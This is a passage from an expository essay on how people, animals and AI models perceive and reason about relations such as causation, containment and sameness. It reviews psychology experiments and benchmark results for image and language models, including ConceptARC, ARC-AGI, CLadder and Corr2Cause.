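The impression depends on more than the collision. In another display, the red square was the last in a row of five, and the other four had set off one by one before the black square arrived. The collision was the same, but the launching rating fell from 8.6 to 2.9.

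In a sense, Michotte's display proves Hume right that we never see one ball make another move. A computer draws both squares and neither pushes the other, so the causal relation people report can't have reached their eyes. Their impression also doesn't match real collisions, because people see all the force as coming from the first object, when in fact the second pushes back just as hard. So Cudworth was right that the observer supplies something. But he thought the intellect supplied it by comparing the parts, and people seem to see launching without having to work it out.

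Adults have watched thousands of collisions, so their impression could still come from habit, as Hume thought. Experiments on babies provide a little evidence against this. Researchers showed six-month-olds a film of a launch until they lost interest, then played it backwards. The babies' interest returned, but not when the film showed a launch with a delay. Reversing either film changes the direction of motion and the order in which the objects move, but only reversing the launch without a delay also changes which object seems to push the other. The babies apparently noticed that change. They could still have learned a good deal about collisions in six months, however. *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons* notes that newborns already attend more to the continuous movement of a launch than to similar events with gaps, though this could be a preference for smooth motion.

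### Adapting to causes

Someone who stares at a waterfall and then looks at something stationary will see it drift upwards. Many psychologists take such aftereffects as evidence that vision itself registers a feature, because reasoning rarely produces them. Rolfs, Dambacher and Cavanagh (2013) looked for an aftereffect of seeing one thing cause another.

Researchers used an event that people could see in two ways. If one disc stops partly on top of another and the second then moves off, the first may seem either to launch the second or to pass over it. The more the discs overlap, the more often people see a pass. After watching a long series of clear launches, people saw fewer launches in the ambiguous events, but only when these fell on the same part of the retina as the series had.

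Ohl and Rolfs (2025), in *Visual routines for detecting causal interactions are tuned to motion direction*, measured how watching repeated launches changed what eight people reported seeing. Before this, they were equally likely to report a launch or a pass when the discs overlapped by 60%. After they watched 320 launches in the same direction as the test, the overlap at which both reports were equally likely fell to 40%. It fell only to 55% after they watched "slips", in which the first disc travels across the second and stops on the far side before the second one moves. A slip has nearly the same motions as a launch but doesn't look causal. Launches in the opposite direction had a similarly small effect. Neither changing the speed nor swapping the colours of the discs made a clear difference.

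Arnold, Petrie and colleagues (2015), in *An object-centered aftereffect of a latent material property*, found an aftereffect for how squishy an object looks and argue that this, rather than adaptation to causality, can explain the earlier results. Overlapping discs may look like soft objects pressing into each other, so a long series of hard collisions could plausibly change how people see them. But this aftereffect is tied to the object, while the one for launches depends on where the event falls on the retina. *The Spatial Specificity and Recovery from Visual Adaptation in Causality Perception* reports that the effect of watching launches disappeared when the test was only three degrees away, about the width of two fingers at arm's length.

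The viewers might also have answered differently because they had changed what they were willing to call a launch, without anything looking different to them. But we'd expect a new standard to apply wherever the discs appeared, so the results on location count against this explanation too. They don't rule it out, since people could conceivably use different standards in different places.

If vision does adapt to causes, it adapts to particular kinds of causal interaction rather than to causation in general. Kominsky and Wenig (2025), in *Causal Perception(s)*, found that launches share an aftereffect with some other events, such as one object making another burst or change state. But events in which one object hits another and keeps pushing it along have a separate aftereffect. Vision seems to have ways of detecting a few kinds of interaction, each of which works for many different objects.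 By the working definition, that is some grasp of causal relations, but it isn't enough for anyone to know that a flame melts wax.

### One thing in or on another

Alon Hafri and Chaz Firestone have argued that vision extracts several relations quickly and automatically, including containment, support and causation. They look for signs that people register a relation at a glance, without trying, and in a way that affects what else they see. *Causal events enter awareness faster than non-causal events* describes an experiment that supports their claim about causation. Researchers show a flickering pattern to one eye, which at first keeps people from noticing a faint film shown to the other. People notice films of one object launching another sooner than films of similar events without a cause, even though they only have to report when they see anything.

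Hafri, Bonner and colleagues (2024), in *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup*, tested containment and support. They photographed eleven pairs of household objects, with the smaller object either in or on the larger one. They asked 200 people to press a key when they saw a particular picture, such as a phone in a basket, in a stream that showed each picture for about a second. The instructions didn't mention relations. People were generally accurate, but when looking for the phone in the basket, they were more likely to mistakenly press the key for a knife in a cup than for a marker on a garbage can.

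This could have been a deliberate strategy, because remembering "in" and "on" is useful when the stream also includes the phone on the basket. The researchers therefore removed that picture in a second experiment, so that people could find the target by its objects alone, but the mistakes persisted.

A more serious objection is that simpler visual cues explain the mistakes. A cup hides the bottom of a knife standing in it, while a marker lying on a can is usually in full view. People may have confused pictures because each showed a partly hidden object, without seeing that one object was inside another. Hafri and colleagues ran two further experiments to control for such features and again found the confusion. No such experiment can exclude every cue. But vision must use some cue to detect containment, so finding one wouldn't show that people don't see the relation. It matters more how people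 respond when the cue is present without the relation.

A cup hides the bottom of a knife whether the knife stands inside it or behind it. *Cross-linguistic regularities and learner biases reflect "core" mechanics* describes an experiment in which adults watched rectangles repeatedly sink into containers or slide behind screens. Sometimes a rectangle changed slightly in width or height. With the containers, the adults noticed changes in width more often than changes in height, but with the screens they noticed both equally well. Width determines whether an object fits into a container, but not whether it can go behind a screen. Most participants said they had never noticed that there were two kinds of event, so their visual systems apparently distinguished being inside something from being hidden behind it without their knowledge.

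These results are hard to reconcile with Cudworth's claim that sense takes in only colours, shapes and motions. He could reply that whatever picks out containment is by definition part of the mind, but then the mind's contribution would include quick, automatic processes as well as the deliberate comparison he described. The mistakes also can't show whether people registered which object was the container, because the smaller object in the photographs was always in or on the larger one. Testing this would require pairs that could swap roles, such as two boxes that each unfold to hold the other.

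### Matching a relation to a relation

*A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons* tested whether monkeys see launches as we do. Baboons and people learned to sort launches from similar events with a delay, a gap or both. People learned more easily when the groups separated causal from non-causal events. The baboons also learned to tell the events apart, but this grouping didn't make it easier for them. They may have looked for delays and gaps without seeing anything as a cause.

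Most research on animals has used a simpler relation, sameness. In a same-different task, an animal makes one response if two items match and another if they don't. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes pigeons that learned this task with a large set of colour photographs and did very well with photographs they had never seen.

Relational matching-to-sample is harder. Suppose the sample is a pair of triangles, and the animal can choose either a pair of squares or a circle with a star. Neither choice contains a triangle, so the animal can't match the items themselves. The squares are correct because they are the same as each other, as the triangles are. If the next sample is a cross with a heart, the circle with the star is correct, and an animal that always preferred matching pairs would get this trial wrong.

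Chimpanzees can do relational matching, at least if they have learned to use tokens for "same" and "different". Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson reported in 2011 that six of their 29 baboons learned the task after many thousands of trials. Monkeys may find it even harder when they learn from a small number of items. In *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, two capuchins worked through seven sets of four items and seemed to learn each set from scratch. Only one capuchin, Roberta, mastered relational matching, first with displays of four items and then with pairs.

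In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues described two hooded crows that had learned only to match identical items, such as cards of the same colour. When the researchers first gave them relational problems, the crows chose correctly well above half the time.

Ducklings need even less experience to respond to relations. Soon after hatching, a duckling learns to follow a moving object, normally its mother. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* describes an experiment in which ducklings spent about 30 minutes with a moving pair of objects that were either the same or different in shape or colour. Each duckling then chose between two new pairs, one matching and one mismatched. About two thirds followed the pair with the relation they had seen before. They had received no rewards and had hardly any time to learn about sameness from other objects.

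Human babies can't do relational matching, but researchers can measure how long they look at things instead. In 2015, Alissa Ferry, Susan Hespos and Dedre Gentner tested babies of seven and nine months this way. After seeing four distinct pairs, either all with matching items or all with mismatched items, the babies could tell the two relations apart in new pairs. In a separate experiment, one pair was not enough. The babies were too young to have learned words for the relations, but they needed several examples to pick them up, which fits Locke's view that we get ideas of relations by comparing.

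### Different or just varied?

These animals might be responding to the amount of variety in a display rather than to "same" and "different". Only displays of different items have any variety, so an animal could learn to tell them from displays of identical items without having any notion of two things being different.

We can measure variety in bits, the same unit that we used for the coins. If pᵢ is the proportion of items of kind i, the variety of a display is

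H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A display of sixteen identical icons has 0 bits of variety, one of sixteen different icons has 4, and one of two different icons has 1. A pigeon that had learned to peck on the right when a display has more than 2 bits would classify every display of sixteen identical or sixteen different icons correctly, but it would treat two different icons as "same".

Edward Wasserman and Michael Young found that pigeons trained with arrays of icons became increasingly likely to treat icons that were all different as if they were the same as the number of icons was reduced. Most people, by contrast, see two mismatched socks as just as clearly "different" as sixteen.

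An animal could also succeed at relational matching by comparing variety. The triangles and the squares both have 0 bits of variety, and the circle with the star has 1, so an animal could choose the squares by matching the amounts. If so, displays of four items should be easier than pairs, because the difference is 2 bits instead of 1. That fits Roberta's progress, though more items would also help an animal that was looking for sameness. The ducklings' choices have the same ambiguity, and *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity* argues that ducklings can imprint on how varied an object's colours are.

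An experimenter could separate the two explanations by using displays that are equally varied but arranged differently. If the sample is triangle-triangle-cross, the choices could be square-square-star and square-star-square. Both choices have two items of one kind and one of another, so an animal that matches displays only by how varied they are would have to guess.

Even an animal that responds to variety would be a problem for Cudworth, because variety is relational. No single icon is varied, so the animal has to register something about how the icons compare. It may still lack the idea that two things either match or don't, regardless of how many others are present.

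### Reinterpreting what we perceive

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, gave the best-known recent argument that human minds differ in kind from those of other animals. Unlike Cudworth, they accept that animals perceive relations and learn from them. But they think only humans reinterpret these relations as abstract roles, which can apply to things that look nothing alike. For example, a person can see that a pump does for a fountain what a heart does for a body. They think an animal can pass relational matching tests just by matching displays on how varied their items are, so passing is no evidence that it understands abstract roles.

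Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, replied that animals may have been dismissed too quickly, since people have often declared humans unique and we don't yet know how relational thought develops in children. The later crow results support his caution, because success without training is harder to dismiss as a trick learned over thousands of trials. Still, even from the start, the crows could have been matching displays by how varied their items were.

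Another commentator, Gardner, warned that in nearly all the comparisons of children and chimpanzees that Penn and colleagues cited, the tester could have unintentionally cued the answer. Such cues could inflate the scores of either group, which is a good reason to prefer experiments in which a computer presents the items.

Other critics accepted the large gap but disagreed about its origin. Gentner and Christie (2008) attribute human abilities to both an inborn capacity for relations and symbols that can express them. Comparing things helps children learn words, and the words then lead them to make more comparisons. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, found the evidence for a gap convincing but asked whether external symbol systems such as language produce it.

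Christie and Gentner later tested this with children. Those under four failed at relational matching, even when the researchers told them whether each answer was right. They did better after certain kinds of language experience. The chimpanzees' tokens may have helped them in a similar way.

Cudworth would have welcomed the conclusion that animals perceive relations without understanding them, like the dog or horse in his palace example. But he inferred that the human observer must have something inborn. If three-year-olds fail a test that they would pass with the right words, at least part of the difference between people and animals is more like the musician's skill, which comes from training. Language can't be the whole explanation, since the crows succeeded without it, unless they were only matching the amount of variety.

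### The kitten that walked and the kitten that rode

Cudworth credited the mind with the activity of comparing. Some psychologists and philosophers think that perception depends on a different activity, moving about. Their favourite evidence is an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963.

*Rediscovering Richard Held* describes how Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark and put pairs of them in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk, while the other rode in a carrier that moved whenever its partner did, so both saw much the same things. They then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just below one side and a drop below the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, but those that had ridden didn't seem to distinguish the two sides. According to *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?*, these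 kittens also had trouble guiding their paws by sight.

Held and Hein concluded that kittens need to move themselves to develop normal visual skills. But to avoid a drop, a kitten must both see the depth and know how to adjust its steps. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* reports the objection that both kittens may have seen the same thing, and that the one in the carrier had no chance to connect what it saw with how to move. Held and Hein also found that the carried kittens behaved normally after two days of freedom in a lighted room. This fits the objection, although two days might also be enough to learn to see depth.

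A later team repeated the experiment with two new groups. Some kittens rode in a cart whose movements they could control, and others sat in a stationary cart with something interesting to watch. Both groups learned to avoid the drop, though they hadn't walked. Perhaps the original passengers hadn't learned this because they had little reason to pay attention.

A kitten that walks learns how each step changes its view, much as someone who forces a light on learns what the light controls. A kitten that is carried along receives nearly the same images but learns nothing about the effects of its own steps. This is a good reason to expect active movement to help an animal learn about causes.

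But the experiment doesn't test Cudworth's claim about comparing, because the passenger was free to compare any two things it saw, and the walker might never have compared anything. A test of comparison would have to keep the kittens' movements the same and vary their visual task. For instance, two kittens could ride side by side, one getting food whenever a light came on and the other only when the nearer of two lights did. If the second kitten later did better on the cliff, comparing would have made the difference.

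## Tests of relational concepts in image models

Researchers have also given the same-different task to artificial networks that process images. "Same" is harder for a network to learn than "cat". Most cats have ears, fur and whiskers, and a network can learn to respond to those. But a picture of two identical stars and a picture of two identical spoons have in common only that the two items in each picture match. A network can therefore label its training pictures correctly, by memorising them or by relying on some incidental detail, and still be unable to judge whether two new shapes are the same.

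Convolutional networks, the standard design for recognising images in the 2010s, pass small filters over every part of a picture and combine the results layer by layer, so they can compare two distant items only in the deeper layers. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) report in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* that, in earlier studies, convolutional networks trained from scratch on pairs of squiggles tended to memorise them and couldn't judge whether new pairs matched. Networks with a special mechanism for relations did better on this task but worse on other visual tasks. This seemed to give Cudworth some support, since the networks that could compare things were mostly those that engineers had given a mechanism for comparing.

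### Learning "same" from one kind of picture

Tartaglini and colleagues tested two ordinary designs, a convolutional network called ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens, so any patch can draw on any other from the first layer. Some networks started with random weights. Others had already learned either to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or to match 400 million pictures with their captions, a method called CLIP.

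Each network then learned the task from 6,400 pictures of one kind: squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, or photographs of objects. The researchers tested it on all four kinds, using objects that did not appear in those 6,400 pictures. The vision transformers with CLIP pretraining did best. The table gives their median accuracy over five training runs; guessing would give 50%.

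| Learned from | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

A transformer fine-tuned only on squiggles was almost perfect on photographs, although one of the five runs did much worse. Without pretraining, neither design beat chance on squiggles.

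Training on photographs prepared networks poorly for squiggles, probably because different objects usually differ in colour and texture, so a network can ignore their shapes. The researchers tested this with pairs that matched in only some respects. A transformer trained from scratch on coloured shapes answered "same" for 86% of the pairs that matched only in colour. It had learned a relation that applied to new objects, but not the intended one. CLIP pretraining cut this to 12%, but the network still answered "same" for 89% of pairs with the same colour and texture but different shapes. When it was trained on plain grey silhouettes instead, that error rate was only 2%.

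The matching items in all these pictures were identical pixel for pixel, so a network could have compared pixels instead of objects. The researchers therefore made realistic 3D scenes in which two copies of an object stood on a table at different angles. With no further training, the CLIP transformers were right 80–90% of the time, while the other networks failed to generalise consistently.

Networks can evidently learn sameness without being designed to compare things, but they need far more data than babies, who can learn the relation from fewer than ten examples. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that CLIP may help because its pictures are numerous and varied, or because some captions contain phrases such as "same" and "two of". If the captions matter, CLIP would resemble the children who did better at relational matching after certain kinds of language experience.

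### Describing objects, then comparing them

A network could answer correctly in several ways, so *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens inside vision transformers during two tasks. In the first, the network had to say whether two objects matched in both shape and colour. The second was a version of relational matching-to-sample, which took baboons thousands of trials to learn. Each picture contained two pairs of objects, and the network had to say whether both pairs showed the same relation. The correct answer was "same" if both pairs matched, as with two red stars and two blue squares, or if neither did.

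The researchers compared CLIP and ImageNet pretraining with three methods that use pictures without labels or captions. They also tested the networks from the first task on realistic 3D scenes.

| Pretraining | Pictures (millions) | Same-different | Relational matching | Same-different in 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 93.9 |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet | 14.2 | 97.5 | 89.3 | 53.0 |
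| MAE | 1.28 | 98.0 | 93.4 | 52.4 |
| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6 | 87.7 | 50.9 |
| None | 0 | 80.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |

In the early layers of the CLIP network, patches mostly drew information from other patches of the same object. Around the fifth and sixth of its 12 layers, they drew more on the other object in the pair. In the relational matching task, they then began to draw on the other pair. This resembles Locke's account, in which we first have separate ideas and then compare them. DINO and MAE networks had no such stages, though they did well on the simpler test.

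Causal interventions gave better evidence of what the stages do. Suppose a picture shows a red star and a blue star. The researchers located the part of the activations that encoded colour and replaced one star's colour with the other's, without changing its shape. The network then answered "same". The replacement changed the answer only in the early layers, which suggests that these layers represent each object and later layers use the result of comparing them.

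The researchers also altered the network's activations to give both objects in a pair made-up colours or shapes. The network could usually tell whether these matched when they were sums of real colours or shapes. It did less well when they were blends of two real ones, and failed completely when they were random numbers. So the network hadn't just memorised which objects match, but it couldn't compare arbitrary values.

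For relational matching, the researchers used a linear probe to find one direction in the activations for "same" and another for "different". When they added the "different" direction to a matching pair, the network classified the pair as mismatched. Adding the "same" direction to a pair that already matched had little effect. The directions worked whatever the objects' shapes and colours, so the CLIP network appears to have had states for the relations themselves and to have used them. In deeper layers, the probe could still read the judgement, but adding the direction no longer reliably changed the answer, so the network no longer seemed to use the information in that form.

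By the working definition, this is good evidence of a grasp of sameness, at least for simple pictures. But as with the crows, the states might instead represent how varied each pair is.

The DINOv2 network also worked in two stages and had usable states for "same" and "different", but it did no better than chance on the realistic scenes. Even a CLIP network had some trouble with new objects, with one version falling from 97% to 91% in relational matching when all the shapes and colours were new.

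A network may fail because it represents the objects badly or because it compares them badly. To separate these problems, Lepori and colleagues trained networks from scratch with one or both of two extra goals. One encouraged the network to encode shape and colour separately, and the other encouraged it to attend first within objects and then between them. Either goal alone raised accuracy on the same-different task from 77% to about 94%. Accuracy on relational matching stayed near chance until they used both goals, which raised it to 94%, or to 77% for combinations of shape and colour that had not appeared in training.

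### Who is chasing whom

Swapping two objects doesn't change whether they are the same, so experiments on sameness can't show whether an image model distinguishes a dog chasing a cat from a cat chasing a dog. Winoground, a test from 2022, was designed to check this, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025). Each of its 400 examples has two pictures and two captions, and *Bridging the Gap Between Multimodal Foundation Models and World Models* (2025) notes that the captions use identical words in a different order. The same design works for position, as with a cup on a book and a book on a cup.

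A model like CLIP scores how well each picture matches each caption. To pass an example in full, it must score both correct pairs above both incorrect ones. Random scores would do this 16.7% of the time. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports that CLIP passed 8.75% of the examples and the largest version of SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, passed 13.25%.

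A model can do worse than chance by consistently favouring one caption, because it then chooses that caption for both pictures. A model that ignored word order would give both captions equal scores and never pass.

In 2023, researchers using a much larger test called ARO concluded that models of this kind tend to treat a caption as an unordered set of words. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of BLIP, which chose "the grass is eating the horse" over the correct caption with 81% confidence. CLIP's training may encourage this because it involves picking out a picture's caption from many others. If no other caption mentions both a horse and grass, CLIP can pick the right one without distinguishing which is eating which.

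ARO has a flaw that could make models look better than they are. A program that never receives the picture can reject the caption that says the grass is eating the horse, because grass doesn't eat horses. A later test, SugarCrepe, uses more natural wrong captions, so programs without the pictures can only guess. Winoground avoids the problem by making each caption right for one of the pictures.

The best Winoground score among openly available systems had reached 66% by March 2026, according to *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning*. That is far above chance, so the old failures don't apply to every model that links images and text. But the top-scoring method also used hand-written rules to extract who does what to whom from each caption, so the score doesn't show how well the model would track those roles by itself.

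### Right answers and intended rules

In ConceptARC, a system must find the relevant relation without being told what it is. Each task shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks cover 16 concepts, including "inside and outside", "above and below" and "same and different". When the test first appeared in 2023, people got 91% right and the language model GPT-4 got 25%, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

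In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three later models to state the rule as well as produce the new grid. The models received each grid either as an image or as rows of numbers, with one number per colour. When it received numbers and could run code, OpenAI's o3 got 76% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people on their first attempt.

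In one task, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the least common colour codes, sorted them and took the second smallest. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer. But the codes were arbitrary, so renumbering the colours could have changed the rule's answer without changing the picture.

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The format may explain some of the difference, since people saw colours and couldn't have used the codes. Beger and colleagues also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. A model might not follow the rule it states, though its grid fit the rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

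For images, by contrast, the scores understated how often the model found the right relation. The same model got only 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the tasks. It often found the right relation and then failed to draw the result, so a low score doesn't show that a model missed the relation.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new tasks, partly because models might have memorised the old ones. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, received the grids as numbers. It solved 83% of the tasks for "center" and 73% for "above and below", but only 40% for "order" and 36% for "same and different". The last two scores are low partly because the model had to discover from three examples that order or sameness mattered, and a single wrong square made its answer wrong.

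The closest thing to a test of parts and wholes was "complete shape", in which the solver fills in the missing part of a figure. Qwen3.5-27B got 77% right. A small vision transformer called VARC, which processes the grids as patches, got 36%, about twice its average across all concepts. A network might do this by continuing a pattern, without treating the missing piece as part of a whole. A more revealing test would use the same fragment in several tasks, as a corner of a square in one and an arm of a cross in another.

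Each new task had ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%, so it often seems to have found a rule that worked for only some of the grids. VARC solved all ten in 2% of the tasks after learning from three examples of each, and in 58% after learning from 24. Three examples may fit too many rules for a network that doesn't already favour the ones people find natural.

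Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' activations grouped tasks more by the action required, such as recolouring or moving objects, than by concepts such as "inside and outside". The researchers did not change these activations, so we don't know whether the models rely on the groupings.

### Current ARC-AGI scores

ConceptARC is a simpler relative of ARC-AGI, a series of tests run by the ARC Prize foundation. Models have improved quickly on these tests. In late 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on that version and 97.5% on the original, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original's private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

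These scores don't show which rules the models used. In preliminary experiments on both versions, Beger and colleagues found signs that models relied too heavily on the numbers usually assigned to the colours.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games with no instructions. The player has to act to find out how the objects affect one another and what the goal is, which is much closer to learning about causes by experiment. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% earlier in 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

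ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two much higher scores for Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% when it could also preserve its hidden reasoning between moves. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

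Astra's notes give some evidence about how it reached these scores. It recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which changes to make in which order, using a shorthand it invented for each game. If it had only memorised successful moves, we wouldn't expect it to write down rules for how the objects interact. Researchers could test whether it uses these rules by altering one in the notes and checking whether its next moves change to match. ARC Prize considers the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

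## What language models answer about causes, parts, order and purposes

Some relations are easier to ask about in words than to show in a picture. A photograph of a hook may not show what the hook is for, but we can ask a language model. However, these models learn from text that contains many of the answers. If a model answers that heat melts wax, it may have inferred this, or it may be repeating what thousands of people have written. A useful test therefore needs questions that nobody has answered in print.

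### Causes

We can learn that altitude affects temperature by measuring both on many mountains or by reading about it in an encyclopedia. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that language models learn about causes only in the second way. A model's training text includes people's conclusions about interventions, so the model can give the right answer by learning which causal statements usually go with which questions. They think this reliance on text, which also includes false claims about causes, explains why models are right about some causes and wrong about others.

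Zečević and colleagues suggest that understanding means learning from measurements. That seems too strict, since most of us also learned about altitude by reading and are still said to understand it. Calling a model a parrot is a more serious charge if it means that the model can't go beyond the causal statements it has read. In that case, the model should fail when the variables are new.

Some evidence suggests that models rely on their training text. Researchers often test them on a few well-known causal diagrams from the sciences. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models could redraw such diagrams very accurately from the variable names alone. Some of this accuracy may come from ordinary knowledge rather than memory of the diagrams, since most people know that the arrow runs from "smoking" to "lung cancer". Either way, the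 models didn't need any data, so their scores can't show that they can learn causes from data.

*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also proposes that models mostly reuse causal knowledge from their training text. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reports that even strong models did significantly worse on questions about news that appeared after training. But recent news might be harder for other reasons, so a better test of the proposal is to change the words and keep the problem the same.

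CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests language models on about 10,000 causal problems. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes, each problem starts from a causal graph of yes-or-no variables. A program computes the answer to a question from one of Pearl's three layers (seeing, doing or imagining). A template then turns the graph and the question into English.

One such problem is set in an imaginary world where muvy affects both zuph and rixq, and zuph affects rixq. Half of all people have muvy. Of those who do, 80% have zuph, compared with 20% of those who don't. The table gives the percentage of people in each group who have rixq.

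| | With zuph | Without zuph |
|---|---|---|
| With muvy | 60 | 70 |
| Without muvy | 10 | 20 |

Suppose a language model is asked whether rixq would be more common if everyone had zuph than if nobody did. The correct answer is no, because 35% of people would have rixq if everyone had zuph, and 45% would if nobody did. A model that only compared people who have zuph with people who don't would answer yes, because 50% of the first group have rixq, compared with 30% of the second. But most people with zuph also have muvy, which makes rixq much more likely with or without zuph. If everyone had zuph, only half would have muvy.

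The invented words keep a model from relying on what it has read about real drugs or diseases. Other CLadder problems use real words but contradict the facts. Guessing would get about 50% of the questions right. When CLadder first appeared, GPT-4 got about 62% right, or 70% when prompted to work through a series of causal steps.

Models that reason at length before answering do much better. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports that on 100 CLadder questions, OpenAI's o1 got 89% right and DeepSeek-R1 got 92%. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives ten scores for OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.6 Sol, most above 90% and the lowest 69.7%.

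The same paper warns that the code behind CLadder makes some answers predictable without causal reasoning. A model could learn these patterns, especially if it has trained on the public questions. A simple check is to delete a number that the calculation needs, such as how common muvy is. A model that still answers correctly far more than half the time must be using something other than that calculation.

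As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, CLadder also gives the model the causal graph and all the numbers. The model therefore has to calculate with causal relations but not discover them.

### From correlations to causes

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a test of whether language models can tell if a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. Suppose that A, B and C are the only variables. A correlates with C, and B correlates with C, but A and B are independent. Then A must directly cause C, because in any other arrangement A and B would be correlated through C. We used similar reasoning about the third light on the sealed machine. Suppose instead that A and B are correlated but become independent once we know C. Then A might cause C, or C might cause A, so it doesn't follow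 that A directly causes C.

To create the test, a program generated the possible causal graphs with two to six variables and grouped those that would produce the same correlations. A claim counts as valid only if it is true in every graph in the group. The variables are letters, so a model can't rely on facts about the world to find the answer.

Less than a fifth of the claims are valid, so a model could score about 85% by always answering "invalid". Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the model's "valid" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of valid claims that it finds:

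F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100, barely above the 26.4 a model would get by answering "valid" every time. A model that never answers "valid" scores 0.

Jin and colleagues then trained several models on more than 200,000 examples. The best was a fairly small model, RoBERTa-Large MNLI, which scored 94.7. Its score fell to 55.5 when they reworded the claims, and to 67.9 when they relabelled A, B and C as Z, Y and X, with especially poor results on indirect causes after the relabelling. Relabelling doesn't change the problem, so the model must have relied partly on the particular letters and phrases in its training examples.

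The models may have failed this way because they lacked a procedure. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024), Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues prompted five language models to follow the steps of a standard method for finding causes. The method connects every pair of variables, removes the connections that the independences rule out, and then works out which way the remaining ones must point. All five models improved, and their results held up when the researchers changed the names or the wording. The models were doing more than repeating text, since they could apply the rules to new variables once someone had broken the problem into steps, though they hadn't found the steps themselves. Models got less help in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026). They had to write down which arrows the correlations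 determined before answering, and no other program solved the problem for them.

### Finding causes by experiment

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models a machine and four objects, some of which were "nexioms". Some machines switched on when any one nexiom was present, while others needed all the nexioms at once. Participants could test any combination of objects before saying which were nexioms and which rule applied.

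Someone could do well on half of these machines by assuming that any single nexiom is enough. Adults tend to assume this when they only watch, and *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models had the same bias. The machines that need all their nexioms test whether a participant can overcome this bias. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which both the objects and the rule were right. It covers 51 adults and 24 attempts by each model on each kind of machine.

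| | Any nexiom is enough | All nexioms needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94 | 67 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 42 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100 | 33 |
| o4-mini | 75 | 25 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46 | 4 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both kinds of machine. It took about ten tests to solve the harder kind, and successful adults took about eleven. Four objects allow only fifteen combinations, so neither had to choose tests very cleverly. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally did worse than the "top" humans on the harder machines. But no model could have beaten those people, because the researchers chose them for having got everything right.

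People learned more when they chose the tests themselves. On the harder machines, 69% of the adults who ran their own tests identified the nexioms, compared with 45% of those who, like the kitten in the carrier, saw the same things without controlling them.

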